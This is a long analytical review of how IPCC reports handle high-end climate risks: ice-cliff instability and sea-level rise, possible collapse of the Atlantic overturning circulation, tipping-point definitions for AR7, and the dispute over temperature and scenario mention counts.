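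The 2021 report also presented the uncertainty as being about when the sea will reach a given height, not whether it will. According to the report, the sea will eventually rise past 1.01 metres in any future warming scenario, over centuries to millennia. Under very high emissions, the well-understood processes alone would probably take it past 2 metres between about 2160 and 2300. If poorly understood processes also contribute, that could happen by about 2110, or even 2090. This framing is useful to anyone building something meant to last, and it avoids the false impression that a rise above the range for 2100 will never come.

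Rahmstorf welcomed the change on RealClimate (2021), pointing out that the extra uncertainty goes only upward. But it depends heavily on emissions, and Fox-Kemper and colleagues found that the low-confidence processes make little difference by 2100 under the two lowest scenarios. The 2-metre figure therefore requires the very high emissions of SSP5-8.5 as well as an unstable ice sheet, and a critic who finds that scenario implausible will discount the figure for that reason alone.

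### Ice cliffs

Two kinds of instability could make Antarctica lose ice quickly. In marine ice-sheet instability, the grounding line retreats over a bed that slopes down towards the interior. The ice is thicker further inland, so more ice flows out as the line retreats, and the retreat can sustain itself.

Marine ice-cliff instability is more sudden and is the mechanism behind the highest projections. It starts in warm summers, when meltwater fills the cracks in an ice shelf and wedges them open until the shelf breaks up. Without the shelf, the glacier ends in a cliff in the sea. If the cliff is tall enough, the ice cannot support its own weight and the face collapses. Where the bed deepens inland, each collapse exposes a taller cliff, which may collapse in turn.

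DeConto and Pollard first tried to explain why the sea stood 5 to 20 metres higher than today about three million years ago, when the air was up to 3°C warmer. Researchers had struggled to make models melt that much of Antarctica. In DeConto and Pollard's model, the ice retreated far and fast only when they included cliff collapse. They reasoned that if cliff collapse explained the ancient sea level, it could happen again in a similarly warm future.

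In *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science*, Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison review later research on this argument. Lipscomb and Morrison work at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and Behar works for San Francisco's public water utility. They note that nobody has observed this kind of runaway cliff collapse in a present-day Antarctic ice shelf, so there was little evidence to constrain the model's collapse rate. In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that processes other than cliff collapse could explain an ancient sea level up to 15 metres higher than today's. In 2021 Jeremy Bassis and colleagues found that cliffs fail catastrophically only in a limited range of conditions. That year DeConto's group also revised its estimate of future air temperatures. In the new projections, the shelves break up later and Antarctica adds half a metre or less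 to sea level by 2100, even with cliff collapse.

In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues put a physical description of cliff failure into three ice-sheet models and forced the grounding line to retreat for decades. The ice sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliffs and tended to stabilize them. Lipscomb and colleagues take this to mean that West Antarctica is not vulnerable to runaway cliff collapse before 2100, though it remains vulnerable to marine ice-sheet instability in the longer term.

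The evidence therefore makes the most alarming figures for this century look less likely than before. It is less informative about later centuries, when cliff collapse makes the biggest difference. For 2300 under very high emissions, Fox-Kemper and colleagues give a rise of 1.7 to 6.8 metres without cliff collapse and up to 16 metres with it. They also warn that the floating ice in front of Thwaites, a large West Antarctic glacier, could disintegrate this century.

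### Asking the experts one by one

AR6's other source for high figures was structured expert judgment, a form of the expert elicitation that the InterAcademy Council recommended to the IPCC in 2010. Researchers question each expert separately about unknown quantities, such as how much ice Greenland will lose by 2100. For each quantity, the expert gives a low value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low. The expert also answers questions from the same field whose answers the researchers can check. If the expert's probabilities are sound, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low values, 45% between the low and middle values, and so on. The researchers give more weight to the experts who do well on these questions.

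In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, published the best-known survey of expert judgement on ice sheets. About 40% of the experts passed its test of statistical accuracy, a typical share for such studies, though the test was not strict. For a world 5°C warmer, the experts' weighted answers gave a middle estimate of 51 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets alone by 2100, and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Adding glaciers and the expansion of seawater raises that 5% figure above 2 metres. Under the RCP8.5 temperature path, the middle estimate for the ice sheets was 49 cm, compared with 19 cm in AR5, and the top of the central range was 102 cm, compared with 35 cm.

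The co-author blames the IPCC's method for much of this gap. He argues that people who have to agree will settle on the likely part of the distribution, because consensus about the unlikely part is harder to reach. The study's extreme values cannot be compared with AR5, which gave only likely ranges for the ice sheets.

However, asking experts separately does not give them knowledge that the field lacks. At 5°C of warming, the study's 90% range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2300 ran from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.7 metres. AR6 gave the results low confidence, partly because its authors could not tell how many of the experts had counted processes such as cliff collapse. The experts answered in 2018, after DeConto and Pollard's paper and before most of its critics had published, so some of the high estimates may reflect that paper. If so, the two sources behind AR6's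 upper figures are not fully independent.

### Should planners wait for confidence?

Lipscomb and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping such figures away from the main projections. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, they argue that a peer-reviewed paper is only a candidate for knowledge, and becomes reliable when other scientists with different skills and assumptions have tried to refute it. Leading journals reward novelty more than checking, and the press amplifies novel findings. DeConto and Pollard's paper got more news and social media attention than any other climate paper of 2016.

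Planners have to spend money and may have to tell people to leave their homes. Lipscomb and colleagues therefore propose that a claim should justify near-term building or investment only when several independent lines of good evidence support it and a diverse group of experts, working openly, has given it medium or high confidence. Planners can still use weaker claims to test their plans.

Lipscomb and colleagues' main example is what happened to DeConto and Pollard's 2016 result. In 2017 US government agencies issued an "extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres of global rise by 2100. That value came from extending a statistical curve to a probability of about 0.1%, but the agencies cited DeConto and Pollard as a reason to think it could be much more likely. State and city reports repeated such figures. California's high-end figure rose from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 metres for San Francisco in 2018,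 then fell to 2.0 metres in 2024, after the federal agencies had dropped their extreme scenario as less plausible. Lipscomb and colleagues estimate that California's figure would have risen only from 1.4 to about 1.5 metres if the state had kept to well-supported science. New Zealand's planners based their guidance on the IPCC's better-supported projections and had no such reversal.

They also give the example of engineers designing a levee to last 75 years. The likely upper limit of sea-level rise is 1 metre by 2100, with a small chance of 1.5 metres, so the engineers build for 1 metre and leave room to reinforce. Then a new, low-confidence paper claims that 3 metres is possible. If preparing for 3 metres costs about the same as preparing for 1.5, the engineers should revise the contingency plan. If it means buying much more land now, they probably should not.

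Lipscomb and colleagues would rather the IPCC discuss a prominent low-confidence claim, including its gaps, than ignore it, and they praise AR6 for separating its two sets of projections. But they think the evidence now points to less sea-level rise. Citing a 2022 assessment by Roderik van de Wal and colleagues along with Morlighem's models, they see an emerging consensus, with at least medium confidence, that the sea will not rise more than 1.5 metres by 2100. If that holds, AR6's "approaching 2 m" was too high. However, the 2022 assessment relies on the judgment that large ice shelves are unlikely to collapse this century. AR4 also called this unlikely, at least from surface melting, but with low confidence.

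The threshold protects planners from acting too early on a claim that later fails, but gives them less protection from acting too late on one that holds up. In 2007 no model of fast ice flow could have met it, so a planner who applied it strictly would have designed for AR4's 59 cm. Six years later the comparable upper figure in AR5, for 2081–2100 under the highest scenario, was 82 cm. A levee with room for reinforcement would probably have coped with the extra 23 cm, but a drainage system or a building without that option might not have.

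ICCI argues in *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* that AR7 should keep the high figures in its Summary for Policymakers because ice-sheet models still miss some processes and may underestimate the rise. Lipscomb and colleagues could accept that as long as the confidence rating stays with the figures. How readers judge the risk would then depend largely on whether they take in the rating, the question Solomon and Oppenheimer argued about in 2008.

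## Case history: Atlantic circulation collapse and outcomes given without a probability

IPCC reports gave a probability for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) until 2019, but AR6 dropped it. The IPCC made the opposite change for sea level, going from no figure for the worst case to one with low confidence.

The Atlantic circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. Global warming heats the surface there, while extra rain and melting ice freshen it. Both make the water lighter, so less of it sinks. A weaker circulation then brings less salt north, which makes the northern water lighter still. Because of this feedback, the circulation may be stable in either a strong or a collapsed state, and a collapse could last long after its cause had gone. A collapse would cool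 the northern hemisphere, shift the tropical rain belt south and raise sea level around the North Atlantic.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, distinguish two senses in which researchers use "collapse". In the first, the flow falls below a chosen level, such as 6 sverdrups or 20% of its pre-industrial strength. Today's flow is about 17 sverdrups, and a sverdrup is a million cubic metres of water a second. In the second, known as tipping, the circulation shifts into its other stable state, often abruptly, and does not readily return. The circulation can fall below the chosen level without tipping, which explains some of the apparent contradictions between studies.

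### From a likelihood to a confidence rating

In 2007 the IPCC rated a large, abrupt transition in the Atlantic circulation this century "very unlikely" and judged it too early to assess the chance after 2100. In its models, the circulation weakened by 25% on average by the end of the century, with a range from almost nothing to more than 50%. No model showed a collapse.

| Report | Collapse before 2100 | Collapse after 2100 |
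|---|---|---|
| AR4 (2007) | "Very unlikely" | Too early to assess |
| AR5 (2013) | "Very unlikely" | Not excluded if warming is large and sustained |
| Ocean report (2019) | "Very unlikely", with medium confidence | By 2300, about as likely as not under high emissions and very unlikely under low ones |
| AR6 (2021) | Medium confidence that it will not happen | No rating in the Summary for Policymakers |

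"Very unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less. In AR6's summary, Allan and colleagues expressed "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100". This wording describes the quality of the evidence and sets no limit on the probability, so a reader could reconcile it with a chance of 2% or of 20%.

The change fits the 2010 guidance, which asks authors to have high confidence before they state the likelihood of an event. AR6 gave only medium confidence, partly because the circulation might be too stable in the models. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of the IPCC's reasons was that most models leave out meltwater from Greenland. The older ratings depended on similar models, and readers could see this in 2007, when the IPCC's *How Likely are Major or Abrupt Climate Changes* called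 such events "not considered likely" and added that this was "based on currently available model results".

AR6 is therefore less reassuring and probably more honest. It could still have kept an upper limit by attaching its confidence to a range of probabilities, as Helgeson and colleagues proposed.

Some readers attribute to the IPCC a probability of collapse that the sentence in the Summary for Policymakers doesn't give. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) cites AR6 as rating a collapse "very unlikely (medium confidence)", which is the wording of the 2019 report. The SU School for Climate Studies at Stellenbosch University and the climate news site Carbon Brief both report that the IPCC considers a collapse before 2100 unlikely. All three are specialist readers, and a planner or journalist is unlikely to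 read the sentence more accurately.

Allan and colleagues were much firmer about the consequences. If the circulation did collapse, they wrote, it would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather, with weaker African and Asian monsoons and a drier Europe. This follows the 2010 note's advice to rate a cause and its effects separately.

### Warning signs in the temperature record

The most alarming estimate since AR6 came from Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures going back to 1870 as a proxy. They subtracted twice the global average from the temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic, which cools relative to the rest of the ocean when less heat arrives.

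Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's method uses the fact that a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If the system returns to its average at a rate α while random shocks of size σ push it away, its fluctuations have a variance of σ²/2α, and the correlation between one month's value and the next is e^(−αΔt), where Δt is one month. Both rise as α falls towards zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen measured them in moving 50-year windows and worked out how far the system had moved towards its critical point. Assuming that it would keep approaching at a steady pace, they estimated that the circulation would tip around the middle of the century, with a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109.

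That interval covers the statistical uncertainty, provided that the temperature record tracks the circulation, the real ocean has a tipping point of the type in the equation, and the approach to it is steady. The paper also notes that random variation could tip the system before the calculated date.

Other researchers have found the method unreliable. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) tested the usual statistical signals on a simulated collapse whose timing was known, and the results depended on which period before the collapse was analysed. In June 2026, 61 specialists from 11 countries met to discuss the evidence. Their report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), records broad agreement that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose"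 in the real world. The participants were particularly worried about false alarms, and they disagreed deeply about whether the patch of cool water south of Greenland is a reliable measure of the circulation. The range of 2037 to 2109 therefore can't replace the probability that the IPCC withdrew.

### Model experiments

Van Westen and colleagues made the circulation collapse in a full climate model by slowly adding fresh water to the North Atlantic. They used this run to derive a physics-based warning sign, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. They concluded from estimates of the present-day ocean that the circulation is "on route to tipping", but did not give a date.

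van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, found another possible sign in a detailed ocean simulation. A few decades before the collapse, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years. Satellites have recorded a northward trend in the same area since 1993, though the abrupt jump was the warning in the simulation.

Both simulations add fresh water to cause the collapse, and MacGilchrist and colleagues report growing recognition that warming acts differently. Warmer air may weaken the circulation mainly by keeping the ocean from losing heat. The amounts of water are also large. Guo and colleagues note that a standard multi-model experiment adds 0.3 sverdrups of fresh water, while Greenland now loses about 0.01. The experiments show that a collapse is physically possible in these models, but give little evidence of how close the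 real ocean is to one.

*Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* makes the strongest case against a collapse this century. It compares 34 models under two extreme tests, an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a large addition of fresh water. In these models, winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained a weakened circulation. The paper concludes that a fall below 6 sverdrups before 2100 is unlikely. But critics suspect that models of this kind are too stable. McCarthy and Caesar (2023), in *Can we trust projections of AMOC weakening based on climate models*, compared such models with observations of the 20th century. The models and observations disagreed on the size of the trend and often on its direction.

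Two studies from 2026 examined the effect of the missing meltwater. Mehling and colleagues ran a model under very high emissions, four times with a high but plausible amount of melt from Greenland and four times without it. Up to 2100 the meltwater made little difference, adding 0.9 sverdrups per century to a decline of roughly 4 to 7. By 2300 the flow was about 3.5 sverdrups with the meltwater and 7.5 without it. The decline was steady throughout, and the circulation recovered when they lowered carbon dioxide again.

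Guo and colleagues went further and let the ice sheet respond to the climate inside the model. The circulation weakened by about 1.6 sverdrups per degree of warming and reached the 6-sverdrup threshold at about 7°C. It regained its strength as the simulated planet cooled, even though Greenland kept losing ice.

Together these studies weaken one of the IPCC's reasons for doubt, but they are less independent than they look because both use versions of the same model, EC-Earth3. They also don't settle whether the speed of warming matters. Guo and colleagues doubled and tripled the rate of emissions and found that only the temperature mattered. By contrast, Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* reports that in simulations by Henk Dijkstra and other researchers at Utrecht University, about 2°C of rapid warming could tip the circulation, while it withstood more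 than 5°C of slow warming.

The agreement that exists on collapse mostly covers the period up to 2100. Some standard IPCC models have now been run for centuries beyond that, and the Potsdam Institute (2025) reported that under high emissions the circulation could shut down in the next century. Guo and colleagues, reviewing such runs, add that a fall below the threshold is much less likely under low emissions but not entirely excluded. The 2019 ocean report had already put the chance of collapse by 2300 at about even under high emissions, and AR6's summary has nothing comparable. For anyone concerned with the long run, that is a larger omission than the change of wording for this century.

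Researchers could in principle estimate the probability of a collapse by running one model many times and counting the collapses. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models (2026)* cites a study in which two of ten runs collapsed, which suggests a 20% chance. But with only ten runs, the 95% interval is about 3% to 56%, and that does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong. Full climate models take too much computing time to run thousands of times, so the paper develops ways to sample rare collapses with less computation.

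### Using observations to choose between models

Models disagree widely about how much the circulation will weaken, even under the same emissions. One remedy is to give more weight to the models that best reproduce measurements. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) describes how Valentin Portmann and colleagues used such "observational constraints" to narrow the range.

Under a medium emissions scenario, the plain average of the models was a weakening of 32%, plus or minus 37 points, by the 2090s. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Portmann's best method changed this to 51%, plus or minus 8, largely by correcting errors in how salty the models make the sea surface. The new central estimate is much worse, but still well short of the usual 80% threshold for a collapse. News coverage blurred the difference between weakening and collapse. The headline of Live Science's *'Nations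 need to prepare now'* called the current "much closer to collapse", while the outside scientists quoted in the article were more careful.

The narrow margin of plus or minus 8 also depends on the method. In 2025 David Bonan and colleagues used observations differently and concluded in *Nature Geoscience* that the weakening would be limited. Guo and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the choice of observations and statistical technique. Until researchers resolve them, the margin covers only the uncertainty within one method, and the full uncertainty about how much the circulation will weaken is larger.

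The June 2026 workshop ended with a consensus close to AR6's. Participants agreed that the circulation will weaken, and that about 20 years of measurements cannot separate the effect of warming from natural swings. They disagreed about whether it has already weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point. These findings don't support a firm probability of collapse, but they suggest that AR6 was right to give its rating medium confidence, and that critics who treat a collapse by mid-century as established go as far beyond the evidence as those who rule it out.

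### What a storyline can tell a planner

AR6 sometimes offered a storyline when no probability could be defended. A storyline starts from an outcome and describes the climate conditions it would require, the order in which events would unfold, and the consequences. Each step has to be physically consistent, but the storyline gives no probability for the whole chain.

AR6's most developed storylines are about very high warming, and another explains how sea level could rise far above the likely range. The warming storylines describe the climate in models that warm more than the very likely range. Many changes would exceed the best-estimate pattern by up to 50% or more, and warming would end well above 2°C even under a low emissions scenario. Because these storylines start at the upper edge of a range with a stated probability, a reader can work out that their chance is about 5% or less. There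 is no such range for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so a reader can't work out its chance in the same way.

In 2023 nine climate and risk researchers, led from the UK's Met Office, set out how to turn storylines into a "toolkit" that planners could use for each high-impact, low-likelihood outcome. They listed four kinds of outcome: unprecedented weather extremes, warming above the IPCC's likely ranges, tipping points, and unexpected human actions such as a surge in emissions. No single worst-case scenario would suit everyone, because people are vulnerable to different things. A coastal planner in western Europe has to consider both the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation, since either could raise the local sea level. An inland farmer in the same region can mostly ignore the ice sheet but would suffer badly from the cooling and drying that follow a collapse of the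 circulation.

For that collapse, the toolkit would have four parts.

1. A climate storyline describes the routes to a collapse, such as fast warming or heavy melt from Greenland, and so which emissions paths are safer.
2. An impact storyline follows the consequences through farming, health, energy and other sectors, and looks for thresholds beyond which people could no longer adapt.
3. Early-warning indicators show whether a collapse is becoming more likely, and whether the warning would come in time to prevent it or only to prepare.
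4. Monitoring keeps the necessary instruments running and helps scientists interpret what they record.

Like the engineers who leave room to reinforce a levee, the researchers would often rather prepare a plan and wait for a signal than pay for the worst case at once. But such a plan depends on the toolkit's third and fourth parts, which are the weakest for the Atlantic. The specialists who met in 2026 did not trust the statistical warnings and thought the measurement record was too short. The toolkit's designers admitted that some parts might be unattainable for some outcomes.

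Planners can still use a storyline to check whether a water supply or farming strategy would survive a collapse, find out which part would fail first, and choose measures that would help whether or not one happens. They can't use it alone to decide whether to spend more on this danger than on river flooding, because that comparison requires at least a rough idea of the odds or a method for deciding without them. When a report presents two storylines side by side, readers also can't tell which is more probable.

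### The Seventh Assessment Report

Thomas Stocker, a Swiss climate scientist who co-chaired Working Group I for AR5, began campaigning in 2020 for an IPCC Special Report on tipping points. Robert Vautard, the co-chair of Working Group I, said at the 2025 Paris workshop that several countries had proposed one for the current cycle. The bid failed, according to WMO's *WCRP and IPCC Join Forces on High-Impact Events* (2025). The outline from the December 2024 planning meeting instead gave tipping points a chapter in Working Group I's volume.

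Stocker welcomed the chapter. He told the workshop that AR6's treatment had been very thorough but spread across the report. A Special Report would have had its own Summary for Policymakers, while the chapter's findings will have to share limited space in Working Group I's summary. Stocker stressed the importance of the headline statements there.

The workshop took place on 26–28 November 2025, a few days before the AR7 authors first met. Its participants reviewed four definitions in AR6's glossary and wanted to change all of them. They objected that "low-likelihood, high-impact outcome" gives the impression that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low, when in most cases nobody knows the probability. They also thought the label gets in the way of communication.

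According to WCRP and IPCC, the group instead proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events "whose probability is not well known" but whose impacts would be severe over large areas. They chose "potential" over "plausible" and "possible" because they wanted a word that did not imply a probability. They also recommended shortening the term to "HIP event", with "event" always written out to avoid the acronym HIPE.

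The term "High Impact Potential" removes a false reassurance but covers fewer outcomes than AR6's label. That label also included outcomes whose probability really is low, such as a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and on a strict reading those would not be High Impact Potential events. AR7 will need another name for them or a wider definition.

Participants also wanted to define a tipping system as a part of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing change once it crosses a critical threshold, and to treat the tipping point as one feature of that system. The meaning of "abrupt" would change from fast by historical standards to speeding up out of proportion to whatever is driving the system. By that definition, the steady decline in Mehling's and Guo's simulations is not abrupt, even where the circulation ends up weak enough to count as collapsed.

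Several of the workshop's recommendations bear on how the IPCC might report an Atlantic collapse. Participants asked authors to

- contrast a world in which the circulation collapses with one in which it doesn't, and put the maps in the IPCC's online atlas;
- write storylines that run through all three Working Groups, from the physical change to its impacts and the responses;
- look at individual model runs as well as the average, because random variation can tip some runs and not others.

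If the circulation collapses in two model runs out of ten, the average of all ten shows only a somewhat weaker circulation, and a report that prints only the average hides the collapses, which matter most. The workshop did not find a way to estimate the missing probabilities. Its sessions on communication listed "How likely are they to happen?" among the big unanswered questions.

These are the participants' views. The IPCC co-sponsored the workshop and lists the report as supporting material, but it has neither reviewed nor endorsed the recommendations, and AR7's authors can ignore them. The title of the relevant AR7 chapter still contains the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events".

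The authors will also be able to draw on an assessment that the World Climate Research Programme began in early 2024. More than 70 scientists, led by Gabriele Hegerl of the University of Edinburgh, are writing it as a single review paper. Hannah Liddy, one of the lead authors, told the workshop that they did not aim to estimate the warming at which each system would tip, and that they were considering a survey of expert judgement to avoid overconfidence. Their draft slides, *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, give high confidence that the Atlantic circulation will weaken and medium confidence that it will not collapse "beyond 21st century", which leaves the period unclear. The slides do not give a likelihood either.

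AR7 still needs a second draft, and governments have yet to approve its summary. Until they do, the IPCC's position remains that the circulation will not collapse before 2100, with medium confidence.

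## Counting what the reports cover: warming levels and emissions scenarios

To find out whether IPCC reports neglect severe warming in general, researchers have counted what the reports mention. Those who counted temperatures found that the IPCC writes mostly about 1.5 and 2°C, while those who counted emissions scenarios found that it relies heavily on the most extreme one. The two groups argued about this in 2022. In 2026, climate modellers dropped the extreme scenario from the set they are preparing for AR7.

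### How often the reports mention each temperature

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted every temperature written as a number followed by "°C" in AR5's three Working Group volumes and the Special Reports of 2018 and 2019. They then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with the probability of that much warming. They took the probabilities from *Climate Shock* (2015), by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, which gives the odds of different amounts of warming for a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

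They compared the counts with two concentrations, 550 and 700 parts per million (ppm). The air held a little over 410 ppm at the time. The policies and plans that governments had announced by 2020 would lead to roughly 550 ppm, and many scenarios pass 700 ppm by 2100.

At a concentration of 700 ppm, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two-thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and received less than 1% of the mentions. More than half of all mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because the count included the Special Report on that temperature.

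A search for "8°C" also finds mentions that aren't about global warming. When Jehn and colleagues checked the mentions from 5 to 10°C by hand, between 0% (for 10°C) and 57% (for 7°C) referred to a change in global temperature. AR5's Working Group II volume mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature that suits salmon. These false matches make the reports seem to cover extreme warming more than they do, so removing them would strengthen the result.

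The choice of concentration is a bigger problem. If the Special Report on 1.5°C is excluded, mentions of warming levels match their probabilities at about 550 ppm, which is where announced policies were heading, according to the paper. The rest of the IPCC's output therefore gave roughly proportionate attention to the warming that governments' stated plans implied. Jehn and colleagues doubt that the world will stay at such levels without radical social and economic change. If they are right, 700 ppm is the better comparison, but the size of the gap depends on that judgment about emissions, which a word count cannot test.

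The probabilities also describe long-run warming, which can take centuries to arrive, so they are not forecasts for 2100. The air held about 280 ppm of CO2 before industrialisation, so 700 ppm is 1.32 doublings. Long-run warming passes 6°C only if climate sensitivity, the long-run warming per doubling, is above 6 ÷ 1.32, or about 4.5°C. AR6's ranges still allow a roughly one in ten chance of that, which is still consistent with the 10% figure.

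### The Paris targets

A year later, Jehn (2022), in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, extended the count to all IPCC reports published up to April 2022 and found about 11,000 temperature mentions. The first four Assessment Reports mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C about equally often. AR5 shifted sharply towards 2°C, and AR6 shifted further, with only 14% of its mentions above 2°C and 49% at 1.5°C. Leaving out the Special Report on 1.5°C lowered the 1.5°C share only to 45%.

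The paper checked for errors using a random sample of 60 mentions of each temperature. About 70–90% of the mentions of temperatures up to 4°C referred to global warming, compared with 10–40% of those above 4°C. High temperatures therefore probably make up an even smaller share of global warming mentions than they do in the count.

Jehn considered several explanations for the shift. The outlook for emissions had improved, but median estimates of warming under existing policies were still 2.5–2.9°C. The estimated range of climate sensitivity had narrowed at both ends, making both very low and very high warming less likely. The reports had not moved their focus to earlier decades, since the years they mentioned were similar in the last three assessments. The remaining explanation was the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments pledged to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it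 to 1.5°C.

The Paris explanation is convincing, but it also weakens the conclusion, because the count treats a sentence about the policies needed to stay below 1.5°C the same as a sentence about what 1.5°C does to coral reefs. If many of the new mentions only name the target, the IPCC could be writing about severe impacts as much as before, alongside more discussion of goals. Counting words such as "Paris" or "target" next to each temperature would help to separate mentions of the target from mentions of impacts. In reply to critics, Jehn reported that mentions of RCP8.5, the highest emissions scenario, had risen by about 10% between AR5 and AR6, which does not suggest that the IPCC was turning away from high-end research.

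Apart from the counts, there is evidence of a gap in AR5 itself, which stated that few studies had estimated the total global impact of warming of 3°C or more. Jehn and colleagues think the gap is mainly in research on impacts and less in research on the physical climate.

### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used both counts as evidence that researchers neglect the worst outcomes. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had worked on both counts. The article called for research into whether climate change could cause societal collapse or even human extinction. It defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and global catastrophic risk as the chance that, within years or decades, a quarter of the world's population dies and systems such as food supply are severely disrupted.

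Kemp and colleagues were mostly worried about combinations of harms, such as a cyclone knocking out the power supply just before a deadly heatwave, or crop failures coinciding with a financial crisis and a war. They thought studies that took one impact at a time, at 1.5 and 2°C of warming, would miss these combinations. They attributed this narrow focus to the Paris targets, the difficulty of studying combined harms, and a culture among climate scientists of avoiding drama, which the IPCC's need for consensus could make worse.

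That October, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but denied that scientists were neglecting them. In the Working Group II volumes of AR5 and AR6, which deal with impacts, RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 made up about half of all mentions of scenarios. Pielke added in a longer essay, *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, that a Google Scholar search found about 20 new studies a day using one of these two scenarios.

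Burgess and colleagues also objected to the scenario behind the article's maps, SSP3-7.0. Kemp and colleagues had used it to project that about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today. The scenario assumes heavy coal use in 2100 and no climate policy, which the critics considered implausible. They preferred SSP2-4.5, for which AR6 gives a very likely range of 2.1–3.5°C by 2100. They cited estimates that this warming would cost 2–15% of world output, while income per person would still more than double in most countries.

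Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that a scenario describes only what people emit. Whether a catastrophe follows also depends on how the climate responds, what impacts that has, how fragile societies are and how people react. A study can use SSP5-8.5 to project wheat yields in one country without examining any of the chains of events that worried them. They also thought that average economic losses were a poor guide, because climate policy is better understood as insurance against the worst case.

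The counts are compatible because a single study can add to both. A model run under RCP8.5 passes 1.5 and 2°C of warming on its way to higher levels. For AR6, Working Group II translated results from different scenarios into common warming levels such as these to compare them. A study that used the most extreme scenario can therefore supply the report's evidence about 2°C of warming. Burgess and colleagues would count that study as attention to an extreme scenario, while Jehn and colleagues would count it as attention to mild warming.

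The scenario count also reflects earlier choices about which scenarios to model. Researchers who study impacts have to wait for climate modellers to finish their runs, so most studies that Working Group II assessed for AR6 used the previous generation of models and scenarios. The group could have relied less on RCP8.5 in its 2022 report only by leaving out much of the available literature.

Neither count measures how much research exists on collapse or cascading failure. Nigel Arnell, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, came closest to settling the matter in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022). He thought there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues recognised, but agreed that most examined direct impacts, not cascading risks. His view supports Burgess and colleagues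 on the coverage of high emissions, and Kemp and colleagues on the lack of research into catastrophic risks.

Pielke also disputed the arithmetic of Kemp and colleagues, who supposed that each of their five factors had a 99% chance of not leading to a catastrophe. If the factors were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Pielke called this a simple mistake and multiplied the five 1% chances instead, which gives one in ten billion.

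Pielke correctly calculates the chance that all five factors go catastrophically wrong at once, and Kemp correctly calculates the chance that at least one does. The reply is clearly about the chance of at least one, so it contains no mathematical error. However, its calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe only if one bad factor is enough to cause one. That is doubtful for some of the factors, since very high emissions would do little harm if the climate barely responded. The 1% figures were also invented for the example, so the 5% is not an estimate of the real chance of catastrophe.

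The two sides also disagreed about whether describing catastrophes is safe. Burgess and colleagues warned that exaggerated fears can lead to cruel or rash policies, citing overpopulation predictions from the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues said that studies of nuclear winter had strengthened disarmament movements. Pielke replied with a historian's account in which the Reagan administration used nuclear winter to justify continuing its arms build-up. These cases show that people can use a warning in several ways, but there are too few of them to predict how people would use the next one.

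### How the highest scenario became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 dates from around 2011, when scientists designed four Representative Concentration Pathways for the climate models behind AR5. It assumes a large expansion of fossil fuel use, especially coal, throughout the century. SSP5-8.5, which replaced it for AR6, has similar heating and assumes fast economic growth. Under SSP5-8.5, the world emits about 126 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, roughly three times as much as now.

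Modellers wanted a severe scenario to show how the climate behaves under strong heating and to let planners test their defences. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) reports that even fossil fuel companies thought the scenario's emissions would be hard to reach. In it, Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, compares using the scenario to buying insurance, which people do to cover the worst outcome rather than the likely one.

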